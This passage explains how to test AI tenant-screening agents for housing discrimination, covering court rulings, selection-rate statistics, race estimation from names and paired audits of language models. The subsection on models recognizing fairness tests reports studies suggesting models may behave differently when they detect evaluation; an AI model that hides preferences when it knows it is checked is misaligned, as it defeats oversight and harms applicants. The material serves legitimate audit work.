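After the landlord turned him down, his mother asked CoreLogic for his file. Employees told her she needed a power of attorney from him, which his brain injury left him unable to grant. A court had already made her his conservator, a legal guardian for an adult. She argued that she did not need statistics to show a disparity, because demanding a power of attorney would inevitably block people with conservators.

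The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed. Undisputed evidence showed that CoreLogic had never received a request from any other conservator. The company had also instructed employees, in a written guide, to take unusual cases to a supervisor, so the judges saw a single departure from policy rather than a policy. They held that even if the guide had overlooked conservators, that omission would not by itself show that the guide would predictably have a disparate impact.

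Arroyo offered one statistic, that people with disabilities made up 11% of Connecticut's population but 100% of those whom the policy harmed. The 100% figure describes one person. The judges replied that the statistic did not show that anyone else had been or would be affected. They added that some people with conservators do not count as disabled under the Act, which excludes addiction to a controlled substance.

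The ruling disadvantages small groups. Bryant had found after the trial that a conservator's request was "entirely foreseeable", since many people have conservators. If such requests are rare, receiving only one so far is weak evidence of how many will come in the next ten years. The prediction in the SafeRent case was easier to accept, because nobody doubts that people with low credit scores apply for apartments.

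Suppose a developer invents applications from people who live on disability benefits, and a rental screening agent rejects most of them. This shows how the agent would treat such applications, but to predict a disparate impact, the developer also needs evidence that these people will apply, such as local figures on how many renters receive the benefits. The landlord's old files may not include any of these applicants even if some are likely to apply in the future, because a group that makes up 1% of applicants has a 13% chance of being absent from a set of 200.

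### The gap, the ratio and the z-test

Suppose a developer runs an agent on 1,200 applications, and it accepts 560 of 800 white applicants and 220 of 400 Black applicants. The selection rates are 70% and 55%. The gap is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 55/70, or 0.79.

That ratio falls just short of the four-fifths guideline, which comes from employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines treat one group's selection rate as substantially different from another's if the ratio between them is below 0.80. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) points out that the commission calls this "merely a rule of thumb". HUD's rule has no such threshold.

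The guideline can miss a large disparity in rejection rates when a landlord accepts nearly everyone. Suppose a criminal-record filter rejects 15% of Black applicants and 4% of other applicants. The selection rates are 85% and 96%, for a ratio of 0.89, so the filter passes comfortably even though it rejects Black applicants almost four times as often. A developer should therefore report each group's rejection rate along with the ratio of selection rates.

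Neither the gap nor the ratio takes account of luck. An agent that treats both groups alike will still accept slightly different shares of any two sets of applicants. The two-sample z-test measures how surprising the observed gap would be if the true rates were equal:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. In the example, p is 780/1,200, or 0.65, and the denominator is 0.0292. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by 0.0292 gives a z of about 5.1. If the true rates were equal, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction in 5% of tests, and it would be as large as 5.1 in fewer than one in a million.

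With a tenth of the applicants and the same rates, z drops to 1.6. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. In a very large test, though, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant.

| Accepted, first group | Accepted, second group | Gap | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 of 800 | 220 of 400 | 15 points | 0.79 | 5.1 |
| 56 of 80 | 22 of 40 | 15 points | 0.79 | 1.6 |
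| 7,600 of 8,000 | 3,760 of 4,000 | 1 point | 0.99 | 2.3 |

Chien and colleagues studied 15 enforcement actions over algorithms and found that courts typically rely on both the four-fifths rule and significance tests. Courts generally want a difference that is too large to attribute to chance and large enough to matter in practice, along with evidence that the challenged practice caused it. Only the first of the three results in the table would clearly meet the two statistical requirements.

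### How many applications a test needs

The second row of the table should worry a developer more than the third. Its 15-point gap was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level because the test was too small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 33 points, so the result is compatible with no disparity or a very large one. A developer who reported only "no significant difference" would mislead the landlord, even though the statement is true.

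The developer can avoid this by choosing the number of applications in advance. Statisticians usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. The number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a difference between rates of 70% and 65%, the developer needs 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 applicants per group. For rates of 70% and 55%, about 160 per group would be enough. Many landlords will never receive 1,370 applications from Black renters, so they would have to rely on a vendor that can pool files from several buildings.

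The formula will greatly overstate how much information the test provides if a developer reaches 1,400 files by copying 100 real ones and changing a few details in each copy. Copies of the same file share the original applicant's rental history and pay stubs, so the agent will tend to treat them alike.

Comparing many groups creates false alarms. The Act covers seven characteristics, most of them with several groups. A developer who makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level should expect one significant result on average even if the agent treats every group the same. The usual remedy is to set a higher z threshold for each comparison, which requires more applicants.

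### Whose applications to use

An agent's selection-rate gap depends on the applicant pool. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that a model's disparity can only be determined for a particular dataset, so a firm has to build the dataset it thinks best approximates its future applicants. Suppose an agent accepts 80% of people with long credit histories and 50% of people with short ones, whatever their race. In one town, 10% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants have short histories, and the gap between their selection rates is 3 percentage points. In another, the figures are 10% and 60%, and the same agent's gap is 15 points.

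A landlord's past applications are the obvious source of test data. They contain the messy documents the agent will have to read, and the developer does not need to know who later paid the rent, because a selection rate depends only on the agent's decisions. But those applicants responded to the landlord's old advertisements, rents and rules, and a new agent may attract different people.

Data on local renters avoid that problem. A survey can show how many Black and white renters in a county earn three times the rent, which is enough to test a fixed income rule, but testing an agent requires whole applications. The developer can give more weight to existing files that resemble underrepresented local renters, or write synthetic files to match the survey. Either way, the developer has to guess how details in the documents vary together, such as whether renters with irregular wages also have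 positive references.

National data are the easiest to find but usually the least representative of the landlord's applicants. In her 2020 pretrial ruling in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, in the District of Connecticut, Judge Bryant identified at least three situations in which national or state data can substitute for data on applicants. The first is when there is no reason to think local people differ from the wider population in a relevant way. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), an employment case, the Supreme Court accepted national figures on height and weight because nobody had suggested that people in Alabama differed from them. The second is when the rule itself discourages people from applying, and the third is when data on actual applicants are unavailable.

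A screening rule's disparate impact can look smaller than it is when the rule discourages people from applying. Suppose 200 white and 200 Black renters want an apartment, and 160 of the white renters and 100 of the Black renters meet a credit cutoff. The pass rates are 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points. Now the landlord advertises the cutoff, and three-quarters of those who would fail it don't apply. The landlord receives 170 applications from white renters and 125 from Black renters, and accepts 94% and 80% of them. The gap has shrunk to 14 points, and the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate has risen from 0.63 to 0.85, although the same people end up without an apartment.

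CoreLogic objected to statewide figures because Black people made up 38% of Hartford's population but only 7% of Willimantic's, where the Arroyos' building was. Bryant replied that these percentages did not show whether arrest rates were more unequal in one place than in the other. The same reasoning helps a developer choose test data. The share of applicants who are Black determines how precisely a test of a given size can measure the gap, but the gap depends on how credit, income and criminal records are distributed within each group. The test data needs to match the landlord's market on those distributions, which may change after release.

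### Estimating race from names and addresses

Landlords often do not know their applicants' race. CoreLogic had race data for about 80% of the applicants whose criminal records it found and for no other applicants, so it could not calculate a selection rate for any group. Bryant held that companies cannot protect themselves from disparate-impact claims by failing to keep such data.

The most common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It takes the racial breakdown of people with the applicant's surname from the census and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighborhood contains three of every 10,000 Black Americans and one of every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is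 1.2/1.8, or 67%. A related method also uses first names.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested the version with first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. It assigned about 81% of them to the right group, but it labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white, almost a third. About 22% of the voters it labelled Black were white.

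Errors like these usually hide part of a disparity by mixing the groups. The agent that accepts 70% of white and 55% of Black applicants would seem to accept about 68% and 58% if the labels mixed the two groups in the same proportions as in North Carolina and the mislabelled people were otherwise typical of their groups. The developer would measure a gap of 10 points instead of 15 and a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.79, so an agent that fails the four-fifths guideline would appear to pass it.

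Mislabelled people are often not typical of their group, however. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes another way to infer race, cites research showing that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white. If a landlord's agent also favors people from those neighborhoods, BISG counts some successful Black applicants as white, and the measured gap can grow. Xin and colleagues found this effect in car insurance. Using self-reported race and adjusting for nothing else, they found that premiums averaged $2.66 a month more in Black voters' ZIP codes than in white voters'. With estimated race, the difference was $3.42. Mixing the two groups would by itself have reduced the $2.66 difference to $1.71, but both the labels and the premiums depended on where people lived.

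These figures are for insurance. For small-business loans, *STRATA* reports errors of up to 43% in measured approval gaps. There seem to be no comparable figures for tenant screening. Applicants for the same housing may come from very different places, so a developer cannot assume that the error will be small or predict its direction.

Using the probabilities themselves often helps. A developer can count the applicant in the example as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one, instead of labelling them Black. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), probabilities can give unbiased estimates of disparities where fixed labels would not. The estimates may still be biased if the people whose race the method gets wrong also do better or worse with the agent. A correction called BIRDiE addresses this by assuming that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated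 to the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for an agent that reads the applicant's name on every page. A paired audit can check whether the name affects the agent's decisions.

The correction also works less well for women who have taken a husband's surname, since the surname reflects his race and not theirs. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting error depends on how common such interracial marriages are, how much the surname lowers the estimated probability of the woman's own race, and how much these women's outcomes differ from those of other women of their race. The error could be large for one group in a test and negligible for another.

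The best solution is to ask some applicants to report their race voluntarily and compare their answers with the estimates. In states that publish voters' self-reported race, such as North Carolina, a developer can also check the method on local names before using it. A developer who uses synthetic files chooses each applicant's group and so does not have to estimate it, but the files are less realistic than actual applications.

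### Separating noise from a group difference

Turning off the model's randomness, the usual fix, does not reliably stop an agent from giving different answers to the same file. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's output can vary across repeated calls even with settings meant to prevent it. Because an agent takes several steps, a small difference in the first can lead it to open a different record in the second.

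The best recent measurements come from hiring. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four models score the same 572 CVs seven times, for 11 jobs. For each job, they shortlisted the five CVs with the highest average score, then checked how many of these missed the top five in a single run. On average, 18.3% missed it with GPT-6.1 Sol and 29.6% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Ties at the cutoff explain some of these misses.

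Next they added one line to each CV, giving a name or stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Depending on the line, between 3.7% and 14.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's original top candidates fell off the shortlist. Rerunning the model without changing the CVs had moved at least as many people, so a test that ran each CV only once before the change and once after it could have mistaken the higher figure for discrimination. This does not prove that the model was fair, because that much noise could hide a small group effect.

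One of the other models, Laya, gave identical answers in all seven runs, but adding a single line to the files pushed between 11.8% and 23.5% of its top candidates off the shortlist, whichever group the line indicated. Comparing the altered files with each other shows that most of the effect came from adding a line, not from the group it indicated. A developer who compared only the original and altered files would attribute the effect to the group.

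To measure selection rates, a developer should run each application through the agent several times from the beginning, including the searches for records, and calculate the share of runs in which the agent accepts it. The group's selection rate is the average of these shares. Each applicant should count only once in the z-test, because treating 100 files with ten runs each as 1,000 applicants would greatly overstate the statistical significance of any disparity.

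Suppose that in the 1,200-applicant example, 40% of the files in each group are borderline. The agent accepts each borderline file half the time and decides each of the others the same way every time. With one run per file, the standard error of the 15-point gap, a measure of its likely error, is about 3.0 points. With ten runs it is 2.3. More runs cannot bring it below about 2.25, because the remaining error comes from which 1,200 people happen to be in the test. With 12,000 different applicants and one run per file, the standard error would be 0.9. Repeated runs therefore cannot replace more applicants, but they show how much of the result is noise and which applicants' outcomes depend on chance.

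The developer should not reduce the ten answers to the most common one. If the agent accepts a typical white applicant's file 90% of the time and a typical Black applicant's 75% of the time, the most common answer for both is yes, and the 15-point gap disappears from the report. The landlord will probably run each application only once, so the applicants' chances of being accepted will still be 90% and 75%.

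### What courts have accepted in tenant-screening cases

No court seems to have ruled on a pre-release test of a screening agent. In the existing cases, judges have mostly decided whether population statistics can show how a rule affects applicants.

The plaintiffs in the CoreLogic case relied on such figures. Nationally, Black people were more than four times as likely as white people to have spent time in jail or prison, and Latinos two and a half times as likely. The disparities were wider in Connecticut and existed at every income level. CoreLogic wanted figures on people who rented subsidized apartments in cities. Bryant ruled in the District of Connecticut that the plaintiffs had enough evidence to go to trial but not to win without one, because a factfinder could give such indirect evidence less weight. The trial ended without a finding on the statistics.

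She considered population figures more useful in housing than in employment. Many jobs require a degree or unusual skills, so the general population is a poor guide to who could get them. Renting an apartment depends largely on income and where a person wants to live.

Other judges have reached similar conclusions. In *Fortune Society v. Sandcastle Towers* (2019), a New York case about a landlord who allegedly refused people with convictions, the judge admitted an expert's analysis of potential applicants from eight counties but left how much weight it deserved to be decided at trial. A Rhode Island judge went further in *Rhode Island Commission for Human Rights v. Graul* (2015), accepting the whole state as the rental market and ruling for the plaintiff without a trial. In *Reyes*, the appeals court also found statewide figures sufficient at the pleading stage. The families alleged that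 36.4% of Virginia's Latino population were undocumented, compared with 3.6% of everyone else.

Courts do not always accept population figures as evidence of a disparity. In *Ungar v. New York City Housing Authority* (2010), the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Hasidic Jews because they had not shown what share of the roughly 80,000 people who applied for public housing each year were Hasidic. Bryant distinguished the case because the *Ungar* plaintiffs, unlike those before her, had not explained how the policy caused a disparity.

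CoreLogic also argued that any disparity was too small to matter, since CrimSAFE had found records for fewer than 7% of Connecticut applicants. Bryant answered that courts judge the size of a disparity case by case, and cited *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), an employment case in which the plaintiffs established a disparate impact even though the rule affected less than 1% of people. A developer therefore cannot treat a low overall rejection rate as a defense.

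Courts accepted some of this reasoning before HUD wrote its rule. In *Tsombanidis v. West Haven Fire Department* (2003), the Second Circuit suggested that plaintiffs could compare what share of a protected group and what share of similar people outside it needed a kind of housing that the city's fire regulations prohibited. That comparison covers people who would be affected, whether or not they have tried to move in. If HUD deletes "predictably", a plaintiff in New York or Connecticut could still cite *Tsombanidis* to support using a forecast.

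## Paired audits of language models and what they leave out

Researchers usually use a paired audit to test whether an agent reacts to group membership itself, which selection rates do not show. They send the agent applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name, and compare its answers. This method is good at detecting disparate treatment, but it can completely miss a large disparate impact.

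### From human testers to language models

Fair housing groups used paired testing on landlords long before anyone used it on software, and Turner and James date its wider use to the 1960s. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) describes the basic procedure. The organizers choose a white tester and a minority tester of similar age and appearance, assign them the same income and family status, and send both to ask about the same apartment. Each tester reports separately on how the landlord treated them. HUD has released four national studies of this kind, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012.

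One pair proves little, because the landlord may have rented the apartment between the two visits. Researchers run many pairs and subtract the share of tests that favor the minority tester from the share that favor the white tester. If the shares are 18% and 30%, the difference is 12 percentage points. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* calls this difference the most conservative measure, because it assumes that every test favoring the minority tester is due to chance.

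In audits by letter or email, researchers can use names instead of testers. J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets* summarizes a study in which researchers sent 25,428 fictional inquiries to 8,476 online apartment listings in 2020. Property managers were significantly less likely to answer inquiries with distinctively Black or Hispanic names than those with white names.

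The same method works on a language model. An early example, Tamkin and colleagues' *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), covered 70 kinds of decision. A simple version for rental applications has four steps:

1. Take an application and remove every cue to the applicant's group.
2. Make two copies that differ only in the name.
3. Submit each copy in a separate session, with the same instructions and settings.
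4. Repeat with many applications and names, and count the pairs in which the decisions differ.

Pairs with matching decisions reveal nothing about the direction of any bias. If the agent accepts only the white applicant in b pairs and only the Black applicant in c pairs, McNemar's test measures whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, b is 60 and c is 40. The gap is 2 percentage points and χ² is 19²/100, or 3.61. That falls just short of 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

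### An agent that ignores names

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply to a landlord whose screening agent rejects anyone with an eviction filing and accepts everyone else. Ten of the white applicants and 25 of the Black applicants have a filing, so the selection rates are 90% and 75%. The developer runs each of the 200 files twice, once with a white name and once with a Black name. No decision changes, so the audit finds no gap between the names.

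Both results are correct. The audit gave both applicants in each pair the same eviction record, which removed the difference that caused the disparity. Another National Academies passage states that the method "is designed to measure only disparate treatment discrimination".

An audit can even find a bias opposite to the disparity in acceptance rates. Suppose the agent overlooks the filing for three of the 25 Black applicants because of their names. The audit will show that the agent favors Black names, yet the landlord still accepts only 78% of Black applicants, compared with 90% of white ones.

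*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that Bohren, Hull and Imas call the effect of identity on otherwise identical applications "direct" discrimination. Paired audits leave out "systemic" discrimination, which enters through earlier stages of people's lives. For example, two tenants might be equally likely to pay the rent, but one has an eviction filing because her last landlord filed against anyone who was a week late. A paired audit never compares them because their files differ.

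### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of candidates

Most of the evidence on language models comes from hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and say whether to call each candidate. The study used 24,024 pairs of candidates applying for 6,006 real entry-level vacancies. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

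GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. It chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The audit was based on a field experiment that found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at 108 large companies.

None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train their models reversed the bias. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they tested only one earlier model, which is weak evidence about a whole generation.

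A small net gap can also hide many individual differences. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its net gap was 3 points in favor of Black names, so it chose only the white candidate in about 1,460 pairs. Some of those results may reflect noise or a reaction to a particular name. Researchers have to guess how much is noise when they test human landlords, but a developer can measure it by rerunning the same file.

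A landlord should not treat a gap in favor of Black applicants as harmless. The Fair Housing Act also protects white applicants, and the eviction filings example shows that a model with such a gap can still have a disparate impact on Black applicants.

### How the format of the question changes the answer

The same model can look biased in opposite directions in different audits. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave fourteen models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored requests with Black names 0.09 points higher than those with white names. When they ranked several requests together, they placed requests with Asian names 0.067 places below those with white names and showed no clear difference for Black names.

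Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the requests. When the requests differed only in the name, most models almost always split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, which made the racial comparison less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Race mattered much less than the reason for the hardship. People who blamed an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those who blamed their own choices. A screening agent may react just as strongly to a letter explaining missed rent, and an audit that changes only names will not detect that effect.

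In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

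This is stronger than an ordinary null result because Vohra and Ravikiran calculated the smallest effect they could have detected. In hiring, but not in lending or triage, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black candidates as large as the one Lukk found for Asian names. They also allowed ties, so their results do not show how models would rank identical applicants without that option.

The order of the list mattered as much as any demographic cue. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. A landlord whose agent compares several applicants for one apartment should shuffle the list or have the agent judge each applicant separately. Otherwise, if the list follows the order of arrival, people who take longer to collect their documents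 may be at a disadvantage.

Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false finding. When they reworded the instructions, ratings for Black candidates appeared to fall 0.32 points below those for white candidates. The schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, and the gap disappeared once every application appeared equally often with each group's names. A developer who tests only a sample of the possible combinations can easily make the same mistake.

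### When the model recognizes the test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. When the four applications differed only in the name, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When asked to answer in their own words, they gave a similar answer 89% of the time. They had also ranked the four applicants equally every time.

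The models also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and called those comparisons fairness tests just as often. The ties therefore don't by themselves show that the models hid a preference because they knew someone was checking. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so a tie was a sensible answer. Lukk likewise notes that an equal split may be correct when the requests differ only in a name. However, this doesn't explain why the same models produced larger gaps when the comparison was less obvious.

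It is hard to measure whether models recognize a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the racial comparison by varying the quality of the applications, models picked the fairness option from a list 70% of the time, but they also picked it 74% of the time for comparisons that involved no racial difference. In their own words, the models described only 2% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, so the list of options seems to have suggested the answer.

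An audit that finds no disparity may show only how the agent behaves when it recognizes a test. To avoid this, the developer should make the test resemble ordinary work. Each application should arrive alone and in the landlord's usual format, and an agent that keeps notes on past applicants must have them cleared before each new one. When the models in the study saw only one application at a time, none stated unprompted that it was a fairness test.

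The developer should also check that the audit can detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted half-place difference, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.1 places or less. A developer could similarly instruct a copy of the agent to mark down certain names, then check whether the audit finds the effect.

### Realistic context and instructions not to discriminate

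Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can pass a simple hiring audit and fail a more realistic one. They changed the names on real résumés and tested four different instructions telling the models not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Then they added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no.

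All of these gaps favored Black candidates over white ones. They persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from the company description. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the instructions were to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the cue to race or gender changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

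These models are more than a year old, and the newer ones in Vohra and Ravikiran's study did much better. But that study used short prompts, so it does not show how newer models respond to realistic context. A landlord's instructions are likely to include the building's name, its neighborhood and marketing copy, and the developer should leave all of that in the test.

Instructions not to discriminate also failed in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested five models on applicants in Japan. All five favored women even when told to ignore gender, but removing applicants' names eliminated nearly all of the effect. Karvonen and Marks had similar success by editing the model's internal representations of race and gender, which brought every gap below 2.5 points. That method requires access to the model's internals, which most vendors of screening agents lack if they rent a commercial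 model. Whether either change counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on how else it affects the agent's decisions.

Removing the name does not make a file anonymous. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites evidence from nine models that a résumé's prose can reveal a person's identity group even after the obvious details are removed. A rental file may reveal even more because it contains past addresses, employers and letters.

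### Dialect, neighborhoods and other cues

An agent can infer an applicant's group from cues other than a name, and different cues can produce different results. Tonneau and colleagues, whose work the medical audit describes, ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. Karvonen and Marks found that some models favored candidates in a historically Black college's alumni network, even though the résumés gave no names.

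The research closest to tenant screening concerns dialect. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) wrote the same 260 statements in four varieties of English and told ten models that they were evaluating a tenant, a neighbor or a roommate. They then measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "lazy".

In the tenant setting, the models were less likely to call speakers of African American English trustworthy, capable or reliable than speakers of standard American English. The models were also 67% more likely to associate Nigerian Pidgin with "lazy", but Nigerian Pidgin made some positive words more likely too, including "reliable". The effects were only modestly larger than those from meaningless changes, such as whether the speaker liked red or blue. Abdullah and Orji measured the probability of words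 and did not ask any model to accept or reject a tenant. Their results are a reason to test agents on dialect, but they do not show that agents reject people for it.

An agent that answers renters' questions can also discriminate by suggesting different places to different people, which fair housing law calls steering. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven older models to recommend ZIP codes to home buyers in four cities. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. Some models recommended areas where more residents shared the buyer's race. Adding housing preferences often increased the number of models that did so, but prompts about a limited budget and commuting distance mostly produced no steering outside Houston.

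In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet steered Black families to mostly Black areas on the South Side, and other families with the same preferences mainly to the North Side. In Houston, adding preferences reversed the steering of Black buyers. A vendor therefore cannot assume that an agent that passes in one city will pass in another. The study covered buyers and stated their race outright, so a leasing assistant would need its own test with renters and subtler cues about race.

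### What nobody has tested in tenant screening

There seems to be no published paired audit of an AI agent that reads complete rental applications and accepts or rejects them. The large studies cover hiring, lending, medical triage and charitable aid. They mostly vary race and gender, although the Fair Housing Act also protects families with children and people with disabilities. Researchers have tested whether human landlords discriminate on some of these grounds. For example, *Multidimensional Discrimination in the Online Rental Housing Market* (Faber and Mercier, 2022) covers families with young children.

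Most of the studies also test a single answer from a model rather than an agent's whole process. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested agent-style prompts in hiring, lending and triage, and found that in hiring, white men's names scored slightly lower than others. But each decision was one call to a model, and no tools ran. In one version, the model could ask for more information but never received any. A real screening agent might search more records for one applicant than another, which a single-answer test can't detect.

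*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) is the study closest to a real housing file, though it was not a paired audit. The researchers used records of 471 clients of a nonprofit that helps homeless people. They had Llama models predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021, from none to permanent supportive housing, and compared the results with those of a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees.

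| Model | Correct predictions | Average gap in accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61% | 7.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Llama 70B, no extra training | 23% | 1.2 points | 11.2 points |
| Llama 70B, trained on past cases | 70% | 7.1 points | 20.9 points |
| The same, with summaries of caseworkers' notes | 69% | 2.1 points | 9.7 points |

Each gap is the difference between the rate of correct predictions for a racial or gender group and the rate for everyone who reached the same kind of housing. The untrained model had the smallest average gap, but it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Adding the notes made the trained model's errors more even across groups. When the prompt also emphasized each client's best previous housing, the largest gap jumped to 47 points. The test set had only about 71 people, so a few clients could account for much of that change.

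A paired audit would have missed these differences, because they arise from clients' actual histories. But the study measured how well models predicted past placements. Discrimination by landlords may have affected those placements, so an accurate model could learn to repeat it.

### Building an audit from real files

Real applications contain the gaps, contradictions and, most importantly, borderline cases that invented ones often lack. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) points out that an employer that discriminates may go undetected if it would have rejected all the fictitious applicants anyway. Suppose an agent rates applicants from 0 to 100, accepts those who score at least 70, and takes five points off for a Black name. The name changes the decision only for people who would otherwise score from 70 to 74. An audit with only excellent and terrible files would find no difference in decisions.

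The developer has to change the name everywhere it appears, including on pay stubs, in bank statements and in the previous landlord's email. A mismatch could make the agent treat the file as possibly fraudulent. Details such as "her husband" or the name of a church may also need to change so that they don't conflict with the new name. The developer should use several names for each group, because a name can also suggest social class.

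If the agent looks up evictions by name, changing the name on an application will also change the records it finds, so the two versions will no longer differ only by name. The developer should therefore save the original search results and give them to the agent for both versions. This isolates how the name itself affects the agent's decision, but it leaves out harm from mistaken record matches. Someone with a common surname is more likely to be matched to a stranger's eviction record, so the developer must test the search tool separately for these errors.

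The audit also needs a fair comparison with chance. Morla and colleagues found that their early draft had compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two runs of the same file. Under ordinary assumptions about noise, the ratio of the first to the second averages about 2.25 even if the agent treats all six groups alike, because the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. The developer should instead compare the spread among six groups with the spread among six runs of the same file.

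### What a paired audit proves

A well-run paired audit shows whether the changed cue affected the agent's decisions for the model, instructions and records tested. If decisions consistently change with the name, the landlord has evidence of disparate treatment that credit scores and eviction records can't explain, because they were the same for both applicants. A plaintiff may still have to show that the landlord or vendor is responsible for what the model did.

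An audit that finds no changed decisions puts an upper limit on how common they are. If no decision changes in 300 randomly chosen files, the true rate among similar files could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a vendor that screens 100,000 applicants a year, that would be up to about 1,000 people.

The method can also help test for disparate impact if the developer changes a neutral factor instead of the name, as in the earlier example of money orders. At the National Academies workshop, the sociologist Gregory Squires argued that paired testing could uncover disparate impact. Suppose that removing the eviction filing from applications that have one raises the acceptance rate by 35 points, from 40% to 75%. If 25% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants have a filing, and it counts equally against both groups, filings account for about 35 × 0.15, or 5.25 points,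 of the selection-rate gap. The developer can get the 35-point effect from the audit but needs data on the people who will apply to find the 15-point difference in filings.

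## Showing that a screening criterion is justified

If eviction filings cause part of a selection-rate gap, the landlord can still win at step two by proving that rejecting applicants over such filings is necessary to serve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. HUD has compared this standard to the rule in employment law that a hiring test must relate to the job. For a screening agent, the closest equivalent is evidence that the facts it counts against applicants are related to how those applicants behave as tenants.

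### Choosing what to predict

Landlords have a legitimate interest in tenants who pay the rent, do not endanger their neighbors and take care of the apartment. Nobody can observe these things when a person applies, so a developer chooses a recorded outcome as the model's target, the thing it predicts instead, such as a missed loan payment or an eviction filing. As Laufer and colleagues note, researchers usually judge how well a model serves a business by its accuracy, but a plaintiff can also argue that it predicts the wrong thing. HUD's 2020 rule would have given defendants a separate defense for accurate predictions. Under the current text, a landlord may be unable to justify using even an accurate model if its target has little to do with the landlord's interest.

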